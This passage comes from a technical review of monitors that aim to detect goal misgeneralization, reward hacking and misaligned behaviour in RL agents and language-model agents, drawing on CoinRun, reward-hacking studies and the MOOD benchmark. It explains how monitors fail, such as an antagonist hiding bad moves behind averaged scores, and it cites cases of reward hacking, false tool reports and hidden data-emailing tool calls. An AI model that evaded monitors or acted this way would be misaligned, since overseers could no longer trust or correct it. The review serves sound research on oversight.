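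An action density can therefore detect a robot with a different goal, without any examples of bad behaviour. This worked because the training robots pursued the intended goal in areas of many shapes, so the flow could learn what that goal requires in a new layout.

The monitor missed some antagonists that started in a favourable position and could keep control of their target with nearly normal moves. In those runs the two goals required almost the same behaviour, as reaching the coin and reaching the wall do in CoinRun's training levels.

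Averaging over a robot's whole history can also delay or reverse an alarm. Suppose normal moves have an average log-density of 5, an antagonist's have 1, and the alarm threshold is 4. An antagonist that has already made 40 normal moves can make 13 bad ones before the 14th triggers the alarm. In one example that Wenger and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an antagonist early and then cleared it after a run of ordinary moves.

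### When the reward itself is wrong

Most other evidence on behaviour comes from a different failure, reward hacking, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines as gaining high reward by exploiting a reward the designers specified wrongly. In one example, human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp.

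In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent failed only after the environment changed. A reward hacker scores well on the reward it was given, and it can do so without any such change. Unlike the CoinRun failure, reward hacking often makes a policy depart from an earlier or more trusted policy that a monitor can use as a reference.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt created several such cases in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one, an agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly onto the highway, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down.

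They then tested whether a detector could identify the harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not optimal results. While the policy under test runs, the detector compares the action probabilities that the two policies assign in the same state. It then takes either the mean or the range of the differences over the whole run. The table gives the AUROC for two versions of the detector, each using a different standard measure of the distance between distributions.

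| Task and error in the reward | Policies tested | Harmful | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 23 | 7 | 0.527 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic control, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 0.452 | 0.881 |

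Neither version works on every task, and the samples are small. The epidemic task has only 42 possible pairs of a harmful and an acceptable policy, so each pair changes the AUROC by about 0.024. Pan and colleagues also left out policies that were hard to classify, which probably made the task easier. The detector measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful, so it may also flag a policy that is better.

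How the differences are summarized would matter in CoinRun too. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall would choose the same actions on most steps and differ sharply near the coin. The range of the differences would capture that disagreement better than the mean, which would dilute those few steps over the whole level. But a score for a whole run comes too late to warn during that run. It is better suited to vetting a policy before deployment, where it can cover only the situations included in the test levels.

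### Actions and the states they lead to

Small differences in action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy that optimizes this reward usually gives only slightly less insulin than a sensible one, so its actions look similar, but the patient's glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

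A random walk has the same property. Suppose a trusted policy steps up or down with equal probability and another steps up 55% of the time. A single step reveals almost nothing about which policy is acting. After 400 steps, the trusted policy's position has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, and the other policy's mean is 40, two standard deviations away. (A monitor that added up the evidence from all 400 actions would do equally well here, so the weakness lies in judging actions one at a time.)

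Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in relation to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reasonable proxy reward correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. To prevent it, they penalize a policy during training for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure:

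χ² = average over the new policy's visits of [μ_new(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) − 1]

A second network estimates the ratio of the two densities from samples of both policies. The penalty grows quickly when the new policy often visits states that are rare under the base policy.

The table shows the true reward for three of the five environments, where higher is better. The tomato world is a small grid in which the agent can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

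| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Tomato world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 2.35 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −74.8 | −1.29 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | 8.54 |

On the glucose task, penalizing actions alone kept the policy close to the base policy but didn't improve on it. Including states in the penalty brought the result close to that of training on the true reward. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which an operator usually can't measure. The experiment tested training rather than an alarm, so it gives no detection rate. The results still suggest that the states a policy visits contain evidence of reward hacking that is hard to see in its individual actions.

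The theory behind the penalty shows why it transfers poorly to goal misgeneralization. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. Apart from scaling, the bound is its improvement in the proxy reward minus

√((1 − r²) · χ²)

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the wall and getting the coin always go together. If r is 1, this term is zero, so the theory calls for no penalty at all, and a wall-seeking agent is as good as a coin-seeking one. The proof also assumes that the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. Levels with a moved coin break that assumption.

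Those levels also look new whatever the agent does, so even a coin-seeking agent would look unusual under an occupancy density fitted to the training levels. To separate the effect of the agent's behaviour from that of the new levels, the operator would have to run a trusted policy on the same levels and compare the two, which again requires a policy known to pursue the coin.

### Outliers in a reward model

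Two studies of language models combine features with behaviour. Developers often train these models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors, for example by giving repetitive or excessively cautious responses.

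*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model with an information bottleneck, a compressed layer that learns to keep what predicts human preferences and discard the rest. GPT-4 identified responses that exploited the reward model. In the bottleneck layer, most of these lay far from the responses the language model had given before reinforcement learning.

To track the problem during training, they group the current responses into clusters and compute

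CSI = Σ (number of responses in the cluster) · (distance from its centre to the nearest earlier response)

In a training run that used an ordinary reward model and a dataset of requests for help, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI) rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could use such a rise as a signal to stop training. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method reacts with some delay and requires generating responses to a test set.

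Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a simple density. They fit a multivariate normal distribution, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, to the earlier responses' positions in the bottleneck layer. The score of a new response at position z is its squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

which is −2 log p(z) plus a constant. The method flags a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should lie that far out. The share of flagged responses then measures how severe the reward hacking is. If the normal distribution fits well, about 1% would be flagged by chance, so a much larger share indicates a problem. The pattern of outliers appeared with four language models and 15 datasets.

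This density score over learned features does detect a form of misaligned behaviour, but it depends on both the encoder and the reference. In the 2024 experiments, outliers were only weakly related to exploitative responses in reward models without the bottleneck. The reference consists of responses from the same language model before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet learned to exploit the reward. A CoinRun agent has no comparable earlier version, because it can't play before reinforcement learning. The agent that runs past the coin in deployment is also the same network that earned full reward in training, so comparing the two would show no change in the policy.

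## What else would a usable alarm need?

A monitor that detects goal-relevant shifts well can still be useless if nearly all its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare the shifts are as well as on the detector.

Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 contains a goal-relevant shift. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary episodes. In 100,000 episodes, the expected numbers are:

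| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-relevant shift | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. If π is the share of episodes with a shift, s the share of shifts the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

For half of the alarms to be real, the operator would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.1% while still catching 95% of the shifts.

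Even a correct alarm doesn't always prevent a failure, because the agent may succeed anyway. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent often picked up the moved coin by accident. If one shifted episode in five would have ended in failure, only 19 of the 5,090 alarms could prevent one, so a person would answer about 270 alarms for each preventable failure. That may be worthwhile for a surgical robot, but not for an agent whose mistakes are easy to fix.

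The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per episode. A monitor that flags 0.1% of ordinary frames would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of 500-frame episodes if the frames were independent. Successive frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but it is hard to predict. An operator can avoid the problem by scoring each episode by its most anomalous frame and setting the threshold on those scores.

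These numbers apply to isolated shifts. If a game update permanently moved the coin in every level, alarms would jump from 5% of episodes to 95%, and the operator would notice within a few episodes.

### What does calibration guarantee?

Conformal methods, which the robot monitor FAIL-Detect uses, refine the usual quantile threshold by correcting for the limited number of held-out ordinary episodes. Given n such episodes, the monitor computes for each new one

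p = (1 + number of ordinary episodes with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no greater than the chosen false-alarm rate α. With 999 ordinary episodes and α = 5%, an alarm means that the new episode ranks among the 50 highest of 1,000. If the new episode is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, the chance of this is at most 5%. The result holds for any score, however badly the model fits.

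A low false-alarm rate requires many ordinary episodes for calibration. With n episodes, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible sets of calibration episodes. With a threshold at the highest of 19 scores, as on the surgical robots, the average false-alarm rate is 5%, but there is about a 14% chance that the operator's set gives a true rate above 10%.

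Calibration doesn't measure how many shifts a monitor misses, because the calculation uses no shifted episodes. A monitor that scored episodes at random would pass the test perfectly, yet it would flag 5% of both ordinary and shifted episodes. A flow trained on photographs can also have exactly the intended false-alarm rate and still miss almost every image of a house number, because its likelihoods are backwards. The action-uncertainty thresholds in the first CoinRun help-seeking study behaved much like the random score.

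Exchangeability is itself a strong assumption. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) introduces CALD, a monitor for general-purpose networks that make predictions from tables. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts. But its conformal test assumes exchangeability, and the paper lists several kinds of change as outside CALD's scope, including adversarial inputs and changes in how inputs relate to correct answers. CALD also flagged some harmless shifts on five of the datasets.

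### Is the model wrong, or is the input just unfamiliar?

One way to reduce pointless alarms is to look for errors instead of novelty. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the inputs that a model handles correctly its scope, which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones. In one experiment, moderately brightening CIFAR-10 photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A perfect novelty detector would reject all the brightened photographs, even though the classifier was right about most of them.

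One study compared six monitors for image classifiers in 54 scenarios, which combined 27 sets of novel images with two network designs. The novel images showed unfamiliar objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. The results depended on whether the monitors had to detect novel images or wrong answers. For example, the monitor Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting novelty. An operator who chose a monitor by its novelty score could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

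Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from. In the scenarios with unfamiliar objects, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more in the other scenarios.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor together on a network that locates the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended operating range. The second checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy. The third compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages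 in the table are derived from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The monitor of image statistics is the closest to a density detector, and it hardly beat chance. Of the images it rejected, 21% contained errors, compared with 20.2% for random rejection. The internal features were much more informative. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected almost two-fifths of the network's correct results.

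The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With light random noise, the network's error rate rose to 31.9%, and the monitor of image statistics caught every error. But it did so by rejecting nearly every image, including those the network still handled correctly. The monitor of internal features caught only about 12% of the errors.

Errors are harder to identify when an agent pursues the wrong goal. Both studies evaluated their monitors on test images with known correct answers, but CoinRun's training levels don't show what the agent should do when the coin has moved. An internal-features monitor fitted to those levels would also classify running to the wall as correct, because the agent got the coin that way.

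### Could another model fit the training data and disagree?

A different approach looks for shifts that leave room for more than one answer. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call a shift harmful if a model may no longer generalize to the new inputs. Their test, the Detectron, works without knowing the correct answers in deployment:

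1. Collect a small batch of new inputs and record the deployed classifier's answers.
2. Train a second classifier of the same type to fit the original training data but contradict the deployed classifier on the new batch.
3. Train further classifiers to contradict it on whichever inputs remain.
4. Measure the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier contradicts the deployed one.
5. Repeat the procedure on a batch of familiar inputs that the classifier didn't train on, and raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the new batch.

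The Detectron trains new classifiers to contradict the deployed one on a batch of new inputs, but gives priority to fitting the training data. In a batch of N inputs, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so contradicting the deployed classifier on all ten inputs of a small batch counts for 10/11, less than getting one more training example right. If the new classifiers can still contradict the old one easily, the training data evidently don't determine the answers for those inputs. On images and tabular data, the Detectron detected shifts better than earlier methods, with as few as ten new inputs.

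The Detectron comes close to testing whether a shift is relevant to the goal. In CoinRun, a second policy could earn full reward on the training levels and still go back for a moved coin. To flag the shift, a density model would have to assign a low probability to the coin's new position, whereas the Detectron would only need to find that a different action there is compatible with training.

However, a flexible network might find many such differences. It could fit every training level and also learn to turn left whenever the sky is purple, because no training level has a purple sky. Ginsberg and colleagues expect the shared network design and training procedure to make arbitrary contradictions hard to learn where the original model generalizes well. Nobody has shown that this holds for game-playing agents. The test is also slow because it trains new networks for every batch. The earlier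 CoinRun example left only 17 steps for a warning.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different training loss for the contradicting classifiers. The change matters only when there are three or more possible answers, because with two the new loss is equivalent to the original.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster successor, D3M. D3M gives the classifier a last layer that represents a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one. For each batch, it samples many alternative sets of predictions and finds the one that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that disagreement rate is above a high quantile of the rates from familiar batches. The quantile sets the false-alarm rate under ordinary conditions, and the monitor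 needs neither retraining nor the original data.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms on harmless ones. In their tests, which included medical records and microscope images, it had low false-alarm rates and detected harmful shifts about as well as existing methods. But D3M produces its alternative predictions by varying only the last layer, so it has the same limitation as other monitors that rely on the agent's own features.

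### Combining novelty with predicted failure

A monitor can also check for both novelty and failure. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how a robot arm's situation would develop over the next ten steps. The monitor generates 200 possible futures and applies two tests. The first checks whether the predicted states are far from anything in the human demonstrations. The second uses a classifier trained to recognize states that lead to failure.

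Liu and colleagues recorded when a human supervisor intervened and used the states just before each intervention as examples of danger, so they didn't have to collect actual failures. Their full monitor combines a novelty test with a failure classifier. In two simulated tasks, inserting a nut and threading, it led to more successes than either test alone. They suggest that the novelty test responds to broadly unfamiliar states, while the classifier picks up small but critical errors. They give a few examples of this but don't report how many errors of each kind each test caught.

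In a coffee-pod packing task, a real robot and its supervisor together succeeded 92.5% of the time by the third round, compared with 57.5% when an earlier monitor decided when to ask for help. Another monitor, which judged images by how well a variational autoencoder could reconstruct them, missed many failures in the simulated tasks. Success and failure at a tight insertion can differ by only a few pixels.

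The failure classifier has information that a density model lacks, because each intervention reflects what a person wants the robot to do. Collecting that information required a human to watch the robot constantly throughout the first round. A CoinRun monitor trained on interventions from the ordinary levels would learn about pits and monsters. It could not learn that passing a coin is a mistake unless a supervisor had seen an agent pass one.

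### Keeping several goals in mind

Suppose a robot learned to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object in its training. It is then placed in a maze with a blue door and a red window. The goal might have been to reach a door or something red. A robot that tracks both possible goals can visit both objects, in an order that depends on the route and on which goal is more likely.

That solution fails if the goals conflict. Training episodes ended when the robot reached the door, so the data also fit the goals of staying at a door and staying beside something red, and the robot can't do both. If it assigns a 70% probability to the door being right, and being in the right place is worth 1, staying at the door is worth 0.7 on average. Asking a person is worth 1 minus any value lost by asking, so the robot should ask if that loss is below 0.3.

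Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the moved coin in *CoinRun*. Their system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. From these images and the training data, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin.

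They tried two ways of using the candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For the other agent, a person looked at an example image for each candidate and chose the coin, which supplied one bit of information. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the coin reward. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

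| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent agent | 65.4% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent probably did slightly better than random moves only because it avoided monsters and pits. The agent with the human's choice went back for a coin that the standard agent ignored, so it had changed goals and not just become more skilful. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. These figures use a different scoring method from that of Langosco and colleagues.

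An alarm based on this idea would measure something quite different from a density. Suppose the monitor has one reward function for the coin and one for the wall, and can predict where each plan leads. It could compute

gap = coin reward from the best plan for the coin − coin reward from the best plan for the wall

The gap is zero in a level with a new background colour and the coin beside the wall, however unfamiliar the picture is. It is also zero if the coin has moved but lies on the agent's route to the wall. If the coin is on a ledge that the agent would run past, the gap is the full 10 points. Such an alarm would ignore harmless novelty and could show a person which question they need to answer. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test one, and they report no false-alarm or detection rates.

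ACE has serious weaknesses as a warning. It needed images from the shifted levels before it could produce its two candidates, which meant exploring those levels first. Exploring was harmless in CoinRun but could be the dangerous step elsewhere. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidates. A similar published method trains several predictors on the same labelled data and penalizes them for giving related answers on unlabelled data, but it also needs examples of the new situation.

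The alarm's usefulness also depends on which candidate goals the system considers. If they were only "move right" and "reach the wall", they would agree in nearly every level where the coin had been moved, and the alarm would not go off. If the system considered every reward function compatible with the training levels, the alarm would go off in almost any new level, because some pair of them would disagree there.

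### Asking for help

Once an alarm sounds, the agent needs something safe to do. Plaut points out that humans take time to answer, so the agent should act cautiously until help arrives, perhaps by doing nothing. But a CoinRun agent that does nothing in front of a monster may die while it waits.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that an agent can learn by asking even when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent begins with no knowledge of its environment, can't restart after a mistake and never observes its reward. It can ask a mentor what to do in the current state. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

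1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar state in which the mentor, when asked because the state was unfamiliar, chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that state is at most a threshold ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and remembers the answer.

The proof relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's choice there. For any two states s and s′,

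|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. Advice from one state must therefore be nearly as safe in a very similar state. The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and not too complex class.

Under these assumptions, as the number of steps T grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had proved a related result for an agent that only needs to avoid catastrophe. It also showed that without restrictions on the mentor's policy, any algorithm either needs excessive supervision or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

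The guarantee is weak when a state has many dimensions. For states described by n numbers, the bounds grow in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

apart from constants and smaller factors. Over a million steps, this term is about 3% of T when n is 1 and 46% when n is 8, the number of readings on the lunar lander. For the 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour frame, it is 99.9%. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear for large n, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

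### What breaks when the distance is wrong?

The algorithm also has to compute the distance to the nearest remembered state exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem. The distances must reflect differences that matter, although the agent doesn't have to know how to encode states in general. In their example, X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an encoding that treated size as a single number might violate the assumption.

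The same problem arises with the moved coin. Moving the coin in the earlier 64-by-64 frame changes about 3% of the values, while two ordinary levels with different scenery may differ far more. If distance is measured between raw pixels and ε is large enough for new scenery to count as familiar, the moved coin may count as familiar too. The agent would then recall that the mentor ran right in a similar-looking level, and run past the coin without asking.

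Errors in the distance undermine both parts of the guarantee. The monitor described earlier misses 5% of shifts and raises false alarms in 5% of ordinary episodes, with 1 shift in 1,000 episodes. If every missed shift causes irreparable harm, the chance of such harm occurring at least once in 20,000 episodes is about 63%. The agent would also ask about 1,000 unnecessary questions in that time, and it would keep asking them at the same rate however long it ran. The theorem requires both kinds of error to become rarer as the agent learns.

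Plaut wants to train agents that are uncertain about their goal and so have a reason to ask for help. These requests aren't intended to catch a misaligned agent after deployment, since such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. A separate density monitor has the advantage of not needing the agent's cooperation.

### Declining to act

If no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that, on each input, either commits by following a policy it has already learned or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the reward, with some noise, only when it commits.

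In the model, a fully familiar input sits at the origin, and an input's novelty is its distance from the origin. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward. Elsewhere the reward can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible loss at distance d is less than L·d. Inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

The algorithm always abstains beyond a radius of ln T, where T is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that radius is about 14. It divides the region inside into small cubes and commits in each one until the observed rewards show that committing there is harmful. The agent therefore makes some mistakes, but none on inputs far enough out to be disastrous. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero as T grows.

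They also prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits to its first input can have an infinite expected loss if very distant inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from the origin, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average shortfall approaches zero, because the agent can't find out whether its policy works there without risking a catastrophe.

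This approach needs a reward signal in deployment that reflects the intended goal. In ordinary CoinRun, missing the coin earns 0, the same as abstaining, so the agent would have no reason to stop. The proposed version, in which pursuing the wrong goal kills the agent, would give it a reason to stop, at least if dying brought a large negative reward and the agent could try again.

Even then, an incorrect distance could hide the danger. Suppose the distance doesn't register the coin's position, so ordinary and moved-coin levels fall in the same cube. Committing earns 1 in 999 levels out of 1,000 and loses 100 in the other. The average reward in the cube is

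0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) ≈ 0.90

The average is positive, so the algorithm would keep committing in that cube, including in the levels where the agent pursues the wrong goal. If the loss were 2,000, the average would be about −1, and with enough observations the agent would abstain in all 1,000 levels to avoid the one dangerous level.

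## Does the approach carry over to agents built on language models?

A language model can act as an agent by writing commands to tools, such as an email program or a code repository, and reading the results. Its observations and actions are both text, so a single density could in principle cover both. The alarm rule stays the same, but deciding which text counts as familiar is harder.

For the CoinRun agent, the familiar data were the training levels. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), and then its developers shape its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples and feedback (post-training). Plaut points out that developers don't release the training data for most of these models and suggests using a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for distribution shift.

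Even with access to the training data, it could be unclear whether a situation counts as new, because it can be new relative to one training stage and familiar from another. A model may have read thousands of stories about employees who hide their mistakes, yet have seen no post-training example of how to report a failed command. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, argue that post-training is the relevant stage because models learn most of their safety behaviour there. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, leaves pretraining aside and calls an input out-of-distribution if it differs from a reference set chosen for the deployment. An operator can always collect such a set, but an alarm then means only that the input is unlike that set.

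### Perplexity and hidden states

The direct counterpart of image likelihood is perplexity. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(u_i | u₁, …, u_{i−1}))

A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the bits per token, much like bits per dimension for images. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested whether perplexity reflects familiarity, using OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that the perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that text.

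Averaging over tokens can hide a small anomaly, just as averaging over pixels may hide a moved coin. In an invented example, ordinary conversations average 2 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between conversations. If a 400-token conversation contains a 10-token false statement, and each of those tokens adds 3 bits, the average rises by 30/400 = 0.075 bits, or about 0.19 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. If 200 tokens of flattery each add 3 bits, the average rises by 1.5 bits and the AUROC is above 0.99.

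If the agent's own model computes the perplexity, the agent's actions will seldom look surprising, because the agent usually chooses words that its model gives a high probability. So the monitor needs a trusted reference, as it does with other densities over behaviour.

For a language model, the counterpart of a feature density is a density over hidden states, the network's internal activations as it reads the text. The usual novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from familiar text, which Miao and colleagues used with reward models.

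### Unfamiliar topics and hostile messages

Both scores can detect changes of subject or style, but not reliably. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested them with five sources of unfamiliar text on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The table gives AUROCs, with the paper's own method in the last column.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
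| 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

The Mahalanobis score tends to rate posts from the internet forum 4chan as less novel than ordinary text, the reverse of what a novelty detector should do. Saghir investigated how this kind of reversal can happen, using nine features that summarize how a small model's hidden states change from layer to layer. Distance from ordinary messages had an AUROC of 0.444 for hate speech and 0.457 for toxic chat, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features scored 0.644 and 0.656, which shows that the features did contain useful information.

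The explanation resembles the variance account of the reversal in images. A group's mean squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance around that centre. In one dimension, suppose ordinary messages are centred on the reference point with a standard deviation of 2, and hateful messages are centred 1 unit away with a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared distances are 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the hateful messages look more ordinary on average. Saghir found this pattern in both datasets. Stretching the unfamiliar group until the spreads matched raised the AUROC for hate speech to 0.545 but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636. The reversal also isn't universal. In ten other comparisons, five AUROCs were clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive.

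Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. One hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. An agent's history grows with every step, so a score that responds to length could rise during any long task. One of the lunar-lander scores similarly rose towards the end of any flight.

### Can the scores catch unintended behaviour?

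None of those shifts involves a model doing something its developers didn't intend. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test that more directly. Existing safety classifiers have already trained on most known failures, so the experimenters trained their own on a restricted dataset that excluded seven kinds of failure. Such a classifier, called a guard model, reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. They then added a novelty score to the guard model's score:

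combined score = guard score + λ · novelty score

The weight λ was chosen without using any of the excluded failures. The table gives the share of failures caught when the threshold flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. All the monitors are based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
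| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
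| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both novelty scores, because they also count familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The scores helped whether or not those kinds were counted. In another model family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus both scores did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger.

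The gains are smallest on the failures most relevant to agents. A score unrelated to safety would catch about 1% of failures at this threshold, and most results for tools and insecure code are near or below that rate. One example shows why. A user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready. Tool calls always succeed in the training data, so a cheerful announcement normally follows them. The error message is the surprising part of the conversation, and it would be there even if the assistant had reported the problem honestly. A density model might even assign the honest reply a lower probability than the false one.

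MOOD can't test this, because its only unfamiliar but harmless conversations are ordinary ones translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged 98.4% of those when combined with the Mahalanobis score and 10.9% when combined with perplexity. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis reference data cut the Mahalanobis version's false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the average share of failures it caught. This fix is easy to apply if the operator knows which harmless change to expect.

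Timing is also a problem. The monitors score a complete conversation, so they could block a flattering reply before the user reads it. But in one example of a hidden tool call, the assistant emails the user's data to a third party before it answers a question about prime numbers, so an alarm after the answer would come too late to stop the email.

Training on examples of other failures sometimes helped more than novelty scores did. A guard model trained on the other six kinds of failure caught 81.6% of the scheming conversations, up from 37.1%, but only 1.9% of the insecure code.

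### Models trained to behave differently in marked contexts

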